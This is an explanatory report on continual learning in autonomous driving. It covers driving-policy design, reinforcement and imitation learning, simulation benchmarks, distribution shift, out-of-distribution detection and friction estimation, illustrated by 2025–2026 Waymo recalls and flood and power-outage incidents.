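# Continual learning in autonomous driving: changing environments and the gap between simulation and the road

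## How learned driving systems are trained, simulated and updated

Continual learning in autonomous driving means training a driving system on data that keep arriving after its release, while preserving what it learned earlier. Engineers first train the system on recorded and simulated traffic. On the road, the vehicle meets weather, road works, vehicles and people that differ from the training data and keep changing, so its operator has to decide when and how to retrain the system. Retraining on new data can erase old skills, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Software can also behave differently on a real vehicle than it did in the simulator, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap.

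The driving policy is the part of the system that learns to drive. It is usually a neural network, and it turns what the vehicle observes into a planned path or a control command.

### From sensor to brake

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the modular design of driving systems stage by stage. When a car on a motorway is closing on a slow lorry, perception software first turns sensor data into objects with positions and speeds, such as the lorry ahead and a van behind in the next lane. Prediction software forecasts how both will move over the next several seconds. Planning software then picks a path for the car, such as a move into the gap ahead of the van, and control software converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A high-definition map often supplies the lane geometry in advance, so the perception software has less to work out. Researchers often study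 the planning stage alone, using a planner that receives already detected objects and a map and outputs the car's future path.

In a modular driving system, engineers can debug or replace one module without rebuilding the rest, but the weaknesses are in how the modules work together. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that good detection scores may be only weakly related to good planning, and that a planner may work from delayed or simplified summaries that leave out useful sensor information.

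An end-to-end network replaces the chain with one trained mapping. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the early example of conditional imitation learning, in which the network takes a camera image, measurements such as the car's speed, and a route command such as "turn left", and outputs the driving action. The term now also covers networks that produce objects or maps along the way, which Guan and colleagues count as end-to-end if training optimises their parts together for the final driving output. Training such a network on an error in the planned path also adjusts the layers that interpret the camera images.

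Tesla describes the software behind FSD (Supervised), its driver-assistance system, as an end-to-end network. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, uses a design partway between end-to-end and modular. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one encoder fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, while a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead when the lanes look clear. A decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path, which separate software on the vehicle then checks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) justifies this check by arguing that people cannot easily understand how a pure end-to-end network reaches a decision. Waymo is arguing against its competitors here, but the separate check does matter for updates, because further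 training can alter any behaviour of an end-to-end network, whereas a company can leave an independent checker unchanged.

### Software that moves a vehicle

A car is a cyber-physical system, in which software and a moving machine continually affect each other. The software receives data from sensors and controls the steering, throttle and brakes. At 110 km/h a car covers about three metres in a tenth of a second, so even small delays matter. In April 2026 Tesla announced that version 14.3 of FSD had cut reaction time by 20%, but did not say which earlier version it had used for comparison. Clubic's *FSD v14.3* estimates the gain at several tens of centimetres at motorway speed.

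A self-driving car's wrong decisions quickly become motion. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected the water and slowed the car but drove on, so the error was in its decision rather than its perception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists loss of vehicle control as the danger. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, contrasted driving with programs that a user can refresh after a mistake.

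### A lane change as a Markov decision process

Each action also changes the situation in which the car chooses its next action. Researchers therefore usually model driving as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of decisions made in sequence. The lane change behind the lorry includes every part of such a process.

The state, *s*, describes the situation at one moment: the car's speed and lane, the distance to the lorry, the position and speed of the van. The action, *a*, is the policy's choice, here to stay in lane or to start moving over. The transition probabilities, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), give the chance of each next state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*. If the car starts to move over, the van's driver may brake and open the gap, or accelerate and close it. The reward, R(*s*, *a*, *s′*), is a number that rates the step: positive for progress, negative for hard braking,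 heavily negative for a collision. A policy assigns actions to states, and training seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" stands for an assumption, namely that the current state contains everything about the past that bears on the next one. Real sensors never deliver so complete a state. No camera shows whether the van's driver means to yield, and the policy has to work from estimates.

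Whether the car should change lanes depends on the transition probabilities. In an invented example, staying behind the lorry earns 1 point, a completed lane change earns 2, and an attempt that ends in emergency braking loses 20. In a city where drivers in the next lane yield 98% of the time, changing lanes earns an average of 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 20 = 1.56 points, so the car should move over. In a city where they yield 90% of the time, the average is 0.90 × 2 − 0.10 × 20 = −0.2, so the car should wait. The car, the road and the reward are the same in both cities, but a policy learned in the first would choose wrongly in the second.

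### Imitation learning and reinforcement learning

Imitation learning trains the policy on recordings of expert drivers. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, adjusts the network until its output is as close as possible to what the human did in the same situation. Nobody has to write a reward function, and the network becomes competent with relatively little data. But Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that the recordings are expensive to collect and sometimes show poor driving. They contain few dangerous events. Small errors also compound. If the car drifts slightly towards the edge of its lane, the training data contains few examples of how to recover, because good drivers seldom drift. The next command is then likely to be worse, and the car moves still further from anything in the training data. ChauffeurNet's developers therefore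 added artificially disturbed situations to the training data so that the network could learn to recover.

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives rewards or penalties, and changes to collect more reward over time. Because it trains on the consequences of its own mistakes, it can learn recoveries that are missing from recordings of human driving. Trial and error on public roads would endanger people, so most of this training takes place in simulation, as it does at Waymo. A good reward is hard to design. In *Skill-abstracting continual reinforcement learning for safe, efficient, and comfortable autonomous driving* (2025), Chen, Zhao and colleagues criticise an earlier car-following model because its designers derived the efficiency reward from a single traffic dataset, which may not suit other roads. Guan and colleagues conclude from the literature that reinforcement learning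 works best as an addition to imitation, for interaction with other traffic and for recovery from the policy's own errors. Tesla's version 14.3 is a narrow example of this use. According to Clubic, it involved reinforcement learning on harder examples of small animals in the road, with specific rewards for acting early.

### Replay, simulators and the two kinds of test

The easiest way to test a policy is to feed it a recording and compare its planned path with the one the human driver took, often by measuring the mean distance between the two paths, called the average displacement error. This is an open-loop test because the recording continues unchanged whatever the policy outputs. In a closed-loop test, the output moves a simulated or real car, and the policy must plan its next move from the resulting position. A policy that steers ten centimetres too far at every step may look accurate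 in an open-loop test but leave the road in a closed-loop test, where its errors accumulate.

In log replay, a simulator repeats the recorded movements of all other road users while the tested car follows its own policy. Waymo calls replay of recorded data open-loop simulation and compares it to stepping into a video, since the traffic moves but does not react to the car. Planning researchers usually call the same arrangement non-reactive closed-loop simulation, because the car's own position does depend on its decisions. The lack of reaction is a weakness because if the tested car brakes where the human driver did not, the vehicle behind may drive straight into it.

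Hand-built simulators do not use recordings. CARLA, the best known in research, is a synthetic environment with its own streets, vehicles and weather. It can generate camera images, so researchers can test a complete end-to-end network in it. They can also repeat a rare situation as often as they like, in any lighting. However, people designed the traffic and scenery, which may resemble real streets poorly.

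nuPlan starts from real traffic. *NuPlan* (2021) introduced it as a benchmark for planners with 1,500 hours of driving from four cities, and with measures for traffic violations, vehicle dynamics, progress to the goal and similarity to human driving. As *Closing the Loop* (2025) explains, the resulting score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. nuPlan has two closed-loop modes, which Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, describe. In the non-reactive mode all other road users replay their recordings. In the reactive mode the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the rate at which that gap closes. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay.

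Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite order. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reported benchmark results in which planners trained on human driving excelled in open-loop tests, but a simple planner that used the Intelligent Driver Model scored highest in closed-loop tests. The learned planners got into situations absent from their training data, and neither data augmentation nor closed-loop training eliminated the problem. The paper notes that the comparison may have favored the simple planner because the simulated traffic followed a similar formula. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces that formula with learned agents whose reactions are more varied, like those of human drivers.

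Open-loop scores carry some information about closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by Waymo researchers who increased data and computing power within one family of networks and found that closed-loop failure rates followed a power law in open-loop loss. The relation did not hold across different network designs. The finding is also about scale, so it does not establish whether a better open-loop score after retraining on new data means better driving.

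Companies now also use world models, learned models that predict or generate what happens next. The simulator Waymo (2026) presented in February can start with a real event, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way, and continue it with generated camera and lidar data. The tested car can then act differently from the recorded car, and the scene continues from there.

### Three responses to change

If heavy rain becomes more common in a city than it was in the training data, a driving policy may not need an update, either because the company trained it on widely varied conditions or because the car has sensors that cope with rain. Waymo says it uses radar partly because it works through rain, fog and dust that obscure cameras. This robustness helps immediately, but only against changes within the range the developers prepared for.

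Adaptation changes the system's parameters or its internal estimates, such as how much grip the road has. It can handle conditions that nobody foresaw, provided that they are detected and there is good data to learn from.

The company can also restrict where and when the vehicle drives. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. Engineers can shrink this domain much faster than they can retrain a network. According to NHTSA's record, on the day of the flooded-road event Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its vehicles from driving at times and in places where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

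Companies often restrict where their vehicles drive while they adapt the driving system. In April 2026 Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, and the company limited freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had found and addressed the causes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo began sending out new software on 16 June, began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June. With the new software, the vehicles recognise construction zones better and slow down when they detect that they may be in one.

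### How fleets receive their updates

The June release was an offline update, in which a company trains a new version away from the vehicle, tests it, and sends it to the fleet. In on-vehicle adaptation, the car changes its own parameters or internal estimates while it operates. This can take seconds, so it suits conditions such as a wet road. But if a car rewrote its own driving network, engineers could not test the result before the car drove with it, and the cars in a fleet could soon all differ. An offline update is slower but gives the company one fixed version to examine. Li and colleagues build their benchmark around offline updates. They train the deployed version further on newly recorded expert driving and test whether the result drives better than the version it would replace.

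Several research systems divide the work between car and cloud. *AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026) puts a small, fast vision model in the car. Vehicles upload data to the cloud, where a larger, more accurate model guides the small model's retraining, and the cloud sends the new version back. Chen and colleagues propose the same kind of exchange for driving decisions. Cars send their driving strategies to the cloud, which retrains the strategies by reinforcement learning in simulated copies of current roads and sends them back. In simulated car-following experiments built from real pavement and traffic data, their method produced 34% fewer potentially hazardous events than a standard reinforcement-learning baseline. Both systems make their updates offline, even if they make them often.

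Waymo's public statements describe the same procedure on a commercial scale. Software that Waymo calls the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records. The company generates better alternatives for those events, trains on them, and tests the result in simulation. It deploys the new version only after its safety process has found no unreasonable risk. The largest models are too big to run in the car in real time, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. A Waymo vehicle can still handle a detour that its map lacks without any change to the network, because it treats the map as one input among several.

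A fault in one software release can affect many cars. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the corrected release of 5 November. Waymo rolled out the corrected release to its fleet in stages until 17 November.

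Tesla also replaces its driving network through software releases. Version 15 of FSD began reaching a first wave of US customers on 21 November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), and Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, set the wide release for December. The driver must still supervise the system. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list a new vision encoder and a navigation model trained on route preferences from the fleet.

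According to the same notes, individual cars also adapt slightly. If the driver twice cancels the slowdown at a speed camera, the car saves that location and no longer slows there. It also uses the owner's parking history to choose a space. The car stores these facts and preferences, but the notes do not describe a network that retrains itself in the car. In July 2026 Musk said that cars would gradually remember their owners' interventions and adjust to them, but Tesla had not said whether that learning would take place in the car or in the cloud, as 赵 (2026) observed at the time in *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！*.

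## What changes around a driving system after deployment

The driving policy usually stays the same between software releases, while the roads, the weather and even the car change. Researchers call an environment non-stationary when its dynamics, observations or goals change over time, so that past data no longer describe it. The resulting difference between the training data and the data the system encounters in use is a distribution shift.

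Some changes alter the observations (what the sensors record of a given scene). Others alter the dynamics (what happens after a given action). A new speed limit changes the correct action without altering either.

| Source of change | Timing | What it mainly alters |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre wear | Gradual | Dynamics |
| Passengers and luggage | Abrupt, from trip to trip | Dynamics |
| Road friction | Recurring, sometimes abrupt | Dynamics |
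| Sensor wear | Gradual | Observations |
| Sensor replacement | Abrupt | Observations |
| Weather and season | Recurring | Observations and dynamics |
| Roadworks and new signs | Abrupt, often temporary | Observations and correct action |
| A new city or country | Abrupt | All three |
| Traffic law | Abrupt, usually on a known date | Correct action |
| Other road users' habits | Gradual | Dynamics |

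### Friction and braking distance

When a car brakes as hard as its tyres allow, friction has to absorb its kinetic energy, ½*mv*². Over a distance *d* friction does work *μmgd*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and *g* is 9.81 m/s². Setting the two equal gives

*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*).

A car braking from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs about 12 m to stop when the friction coefficient *μ* is 0.8, a typical value for dry asphalt, and 49 m when it is 0.2, as on packed snow. Each tenth of a second of reaction time adds 1.4 m.

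Suppose a policy has learned on dry roads to start braking 20 m before a stationary car. It stops there with almost 8 m to spare, but at the same speed on a slippery road it hits the car at nearly 39 km/h. To stop within the 12 m it needs on a dry road, it would have to approach at 25 km/h. Black ice can reduce grip this much while hardly changing the camera image.

The mass cancels out of the formula, so in this simple model a full car stops in the same distance as an empty one. In practice, a heavy load changes how the brakes, tyres and steering respond.

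### Sensors, streets and people

Dirt and scratches slowly degrade a camera's images, and a replacement camera mounted at a slightly different angle shifts them at once. New hardware causes larger changes. Waymo runs two generations of its driving system at the same time and has added a vehicle called Ojai, which KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) says is meant to handle weather.

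Bad weather affects each sensor differently. According to earlier research summarised in *ObsDriveBench* (2026), camera images lose contrast and gain noise, while radar holds up better but gives only coarse shapes. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) reports that fog, rain and snow weaken lidar's returning light, scatter some of it back as false points, and leave fewer points on real objects. Seasons recur, but a company that expands into a new region may face one for the first time. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo said its system already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and described snow as a spectrum of conditions. The company opened service in Denver in September 2026 and was still testing in snow that November.

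Roadworks can make a map wrong within hours. They can also create conflicts between the software's goals. According to NHTSA, in some of the freeway closures behind Waymo's June recall, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or did not recognise the construction zone. New laws, such as California's AB 1777 on how driverless cars must deal with emergency crews, come with notice, but a car can break them by driving as it did before, even if its sensors and handling have not changed. The school-bus failures of 2025 came from a software release rather than a new law.

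The behavior of other road users may change the most slowly. If pedestrians learn that a driverless car always stops for them, more of them may step out in front of it. If drivers learn that it leaves large gaps, they may cut in more often. People would then react differently to the same driving.

### A decision process with changing conditions

The lane change in the previous section assumed fixed transition probabilities and rewards. A non-stationary decision process adds a condition, *z*, such as "dry road in Phoenix" or "icy road in Denver", and makes both depend on it:

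P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *z*) and R(*s*, *a*, *s′*, *z*).

Sensors do not show the state directly, so another function, O(*o* | *s*, *z*), gives the probability of the reading *o* in state *s*. A change in friction alters P, a dirty lens alters O, and a new traffic law alters R. The best policy can therefore change as *z* changes over time.

If the condition is known, engineers can include *z* in the state and treat the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process again. In the two invented cities, changing lanes earned an average of 1.56 points in one and −0.2 in the other, while waiting earned 1 in both. For a policy trained equally on both cities but unable to tell them apart, changing lanes would average 0.68 points, so the policy would wait in both and earn 1. A policy given the city as an input would change lanes only in the first and average 1.28.

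Detecting a road condition helps a driving system much less if that condition never occurred in training. The system may correctly detect that the road is flooded but still be unable to predict accurately what will happen if it drives on.

### How a policy changes its own data

Even if the world stands still, a new policy meets different situations. Let dₜ(*s*) be the probability that the car is in state *s* at step *t*, and π(*a* | *s*) the probability that the policy then takes action *a*. The probability of each state at the next step is

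dₜ₊₁(*s′*) = Σ dₜ(*s*) π(*a* | *s*) P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *z*),

summed over all states and actions. The policy π is one of the factors, so a change in π changes the mix of situations even when P and *z* stay the same.

Suppose a fleet comes up behind 1,000 slow lorries in a week, and 2% of drivers in the next lane refuse to yield. A cautious version of the driving system that tries to pass 100 lorries records about 2 refusals. A bolder version, trained on those records, tries to pass 800 and meets about 16. It faces eight times as many refusals as its training records contain, even though traffic is no more aggressive than before.

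Restrictions on driving also affect the data that cars collect. When Waymo kept its cars away from roads at risk of flooding, it presumably also recorded fewer flooded roads, leaving less data for learning to handle them.

### Measured losses in bad weather and unfamiliar places

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving. They then tested the detectors, without adaptation, on 3,134 real images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset. Mean average precision, which reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct, fell by up to 62.9% at night. The least robust detector, DETR, kept on average 69% of its clear-weather score across the four conditions.

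Buses were the most sensitive class, but there were only 23 of them in the fog images and 57 in the night images. Part of the loss may also come from the switch of dataset, which changed the locations and cameras as well as the weather. The detectors used only cameras and were trained on no night or bad-weather images. The losses therefore measure the effect of leaving a condition out of training entirely, and probably overstate how much a commercial system with radar and more varied training data would lose.

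An unfamiliar city also affects planning. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end network, only on recordings from Boston and ran open-loop tests on it in three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the left.

| Test location | Mean path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
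| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The mean path error is almost the same in Queenstown and One-North, but the collision rate is more than four times as high in One-North. Mean path error is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the mistakes are.

The Boston figure may also overstate how well the network performs. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) point out in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that the training and test scenes in the standard split of nuScenes, the dataset behind these numbers, overlap geographically by about 85%. A network can therefore do well on the test partly because it remembers the place.

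Poh and colleagues measured this effect with NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes from four cities that scores planned paths from 0 to 100 for staying on the road, avoiding collisions and making progress. In the original division, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. Poh and colleagues redrew the division so that each district was used only for training or only for testing. They trained one copy of each planner on the old division and one on the new, and compared the copies on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The copy from the old division had often trained on another drive through the same place, which the other copy had never done.

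| Planner | Place often familiar | Place unfamiliar | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP, without sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP cannot recognise a place, so its drop in score indicates how much of the drop comes from other differences between the two training sets. DiffusionDrive's gap was 6.9 points where an earlier training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. Most of the drop came from complete failures, with the share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rising from 5.4% to 10.6%. When trained on the old division, Latent TransFuser predicted a road that was outside the camera's view but that training drives had passed.

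When Poh and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of training, the planners DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Löwens and colleagues had earlier left out Pittsburgh and found no drop for another planner, DrivoR, but their test partly used artificially re-rendered scenes. Because both the planners and the tests differed, the disagreement is unresolved. A test on recorded scenes is closer to what a company faces when it enters a new city, though real cars often have detailed maps that these planners lack.

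### Flooded roads in 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio in February 2026. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that an empty car became stranded in floodwater there in April. Another car in the city drove on into floodwater on 20 April, and the flood swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 24 April to issue a recall. According to NHTSA, it covers all 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation, with driving systems produced since March 2022.

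The driving restrictions Waymo had imposed on 20 April depended partly on weather warnings. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flood alert, and an empty Waymo car drove into the water and got stuck (Claims Journal, 2026). A videographer for the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) was riding in another Waymo car, which got stuck three times. She said it once drove into a flooded road at normal speed and later took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. Remote staff had to reverse it out twice. Waymo suspended service in several southern cities (six, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*).

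Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September. It had changed its alerts for heavy rain and updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

On 18 November, downtown San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain, nearly as much as in an average November, and at least five Waymo cars stopped in flooded streets, as Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reported. Some blocked traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one that stood in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it. It is unclear whether the driving software stopped the cars on purpose. If it did, the updates replaced one failure with a less dangerous one. Before the next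 storm, on 23 November, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

Waymo's training and rules had probably always missed the case of flooded roads, and expansion into a flood-prone city exposed the gap. Floods are an old hazard in Texas, and the recall covers years of production and vehicles in every city. Better detection alone would not have saved the car in Salado Creek, because it had already detected the water. In Atlanta, the weather did change quickly, and the restriction there failed because it relied too heavily on advance warning.

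### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed the usual number, answers took longer, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

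The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve the car. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

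Cars that can each handle a dark traffic signal can still block a city if they request remote help faster than workers can answer. In an invented example, ten remote workers each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. If 900 requests arrive in an hour, 300 are still waiting at the end of it, and the next car to ask waits half an hour. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

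Here the environment had changed, because more cars than before met dark signals at the same time. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. In the decision process, "ask and wait" was still an available action, but its usual result had changed from a quick answer to a long stop in the road. Preparation was also incomplete, since a growing fleet and a large outage were both foreseeable.

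Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in such requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. This effectively gives the cars the condition *z*, which they could not work out from a single dark signal.

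## Detecting change and adapting while driving

A self-driving car often has to detect from its own sensors and models that conditions have changed. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising situations that the training data did not cover. The car then has to drive more cautiously, request help or correct its own estimates.

### Three signs of unfamiliar conditions

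Engineers can train several copies of a model on different random samples of the same data and compare their outputs. The copies tend to agree where training data were plentiful and to diverge where they were scarce, so a large variance is a warning. The limits of this method follow from a short formula, which *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) applies to reinforcement learning. If *y* is the true value, *ŷ* the copies' average prediction and σ² their variance, the mean squared error of the copies is

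(*ŷ* − *y*)² + σ².

The monitor measures only the variance, σ². If every copy confidently predicts that a van will yield and the van does not, σ² is close to zero even though the error is large. Copies that learned from the same data can easily make the same mistake.

A second kind of monitor checks a network's internal features, the list of numbers the network computes from each scene. It raises an alarm when a new scene's features are far from those of the training data. A related method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of novelty. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns that a powerful autoencoder sometimes reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well. Both methods miss whatever the features leave out, such as black ice. They may also react to harmless novelties, such as a bus in unusual colours.

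The car can also check its forecasts against what happens. A single bad forecast proves little, but a run of them suggests that something has changed. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up this evidence. Let εₜ be the forecast error at check *t*, *f* the probability density of errors in familiar conditions and *g* their density in unfamiliar ones. Starting from zero, the monitor computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[*g*(εₜ) / *f*(εₜ)])

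and raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold. Suppose errors follow a bell curve around 1 m in familiar conditions and around 2 m in unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. An error of 2 m then adds 2 to the sum, and an error of 1 m subtracts 2. With a threshold of 10, five errors of 2 m in a row set off the alarm. At ten checks a second, that takes half a second.

Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that ordinary traffic alternates between periods of low and high forecast error. The high-error share ranged from 6% to 42%, depending on the dataset and the forecasting model. A threshold that suits a quiet motorway would not suit a busy junction, so their detector uses a separate one for each kind of period. In simulated error sequences, it detected a change after 11.2 checks,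 compared with 18.7 for ordinary CUSUM. It took 5.1 milliseconds to run, compared with 38.7 for an ensemble of models. However, the detector was given information in advance about what the unfamiliar errors would look like. Without that information, its delay in a further test rose from 8.2 to 12.4 checks. Guo and Su also created the unfamiliar events artificially, by distorting recorded paths.

The car can fully check a three-second forecast only after three seconds, which may be too late in an emergency. Errors in forecasting other road users are also weak evidence about the car's own decisions, and on an empty flooded road they may give no warning. All three monitors can miss a confident error in a familiar-looking scene, because the copies agree, the features look normal and the forecast error appears only when the accident happens.

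### False alarms

A monitor that checks for unfamiliar conditions ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check has a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000, the car averages 36 false alarms every 100 hours, or one about every 2 hours and 47 minutes. If the car meets unfamiliar conditions once every 100 hours and the monitor always detects them, 36 of every 37 alarms are false.

Two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, so whatever causes a false alarm in one is usually still there in the next. Requiring two alarms in a row therefore prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the checks were independent. Independent checks would lower the probability of a false alarm to 1 in 10 billion. A higher threshold also reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay in detecting real changes.

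Research detectors are still far from the rate in this example. In the test with the 11.2-check delay, Guo and Su's detector went about 2,240 checks between false alarms. At ten checks a second, that would be about 16 false alarms an hour.

### Slowing down, stopping or asking for help

Guo and Su leave how the car should respond to an alarm for future work. The mildest response is to slow down. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, and a false alarm delays the car only slightly. In simulated driving on snow, *VLM-CASE* (2026) compared a controller that had information about the snow, and assumed less friction, with two that did not. The first controller slowed before curves and completed every run. The others completed 6 of 18 and left the lane in the rest. Their average steering error was still smaller, about 0.05 m against 0.20 m, because a failed run ended when the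 car left the lane, so the error was measured mostly on the easy part of the route.

Slowing down on a fast road is risky because a following driver may not expect it. It also fails if the car keeps heading for the hazard, like the Waymo car that slowed for floodwater and then drove into it. Stopping prevents this, but a stationary car can block an ambulance or stand in rising water, and hard braking on ice can cause a skid.

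A remote worker may recognise a situation that the software does not. But an answer takes time and needs a working connection, and many cars may ask at once, as they did in the San Francisco power outage. False alarms add to the queue. If all 3,791 vehicles in Waymo's flood recall were driving with the monitor described above, they would produce about 1,365 false alarms an hour. If each took one minute to handle, they would occupy 23 workers full time. It therefore makes sense for a car to slow down on weak evidence, and to stop or request remote help only on stronger evidence.

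### Estimating friction

If the road has become slippery, the car can also estimate the new friction coefficient and use it in planning. The coefficient is hard to estimate because the car can measure a tyre's maximum grip only when the tyre is close to sliding. When a car brakes gently, it slows almost equally on asphalt and on packed snow, because both surfaces can supply the small force needed.

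Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, tested friction estimators in a simulated drive over patches of different friction. The estimators were Kalman filters, which combine a model's prediction with noisy measurements, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Their estimates of the friction coefficient were off by 0.26 to 0.29 on average, partly because they drifted whenever the tyres were under little load. Versions that ignored measurements when the tyres barely slipped had errors of 0.10 to 0.14.

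Even an error of 0.10 is dangerous on snow. If the estimated friction coefficient is 0.3 but the true value is 0.2, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 49 m to stop instead of the predicted 33 m. Ojala reduced the error to 0.05 by processing the whole recording after the drive. This estimate comes too late for the car that made the recording, but it could be used to warn the cars behind. The simulated driver accelerated, braked and steered sharply on purpose, so ordinary driving would give worse estimates.

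### One update rule, from a dry road to a wet one

Adaptive control corrects a model of the vehicle while the vehicle is moving. Some designs learn from the tracking error, the difference between the planned and the actual motion. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, learn instead from the difference between predicted and measured acceleration, and leave the tracking error to a separate feedback controller. For a single unknown quantity θ, updated in steps, their rule amounts to

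θ_new = θ + Γφε / (1 + Γφ²), with ε = *y* − φθ.

Here *y* is the measurement, φθ is the model's prediction, and ε is the prediction error. The factor φ measures how strongly θ affects the measurement, and Γ sets the speed of learning.

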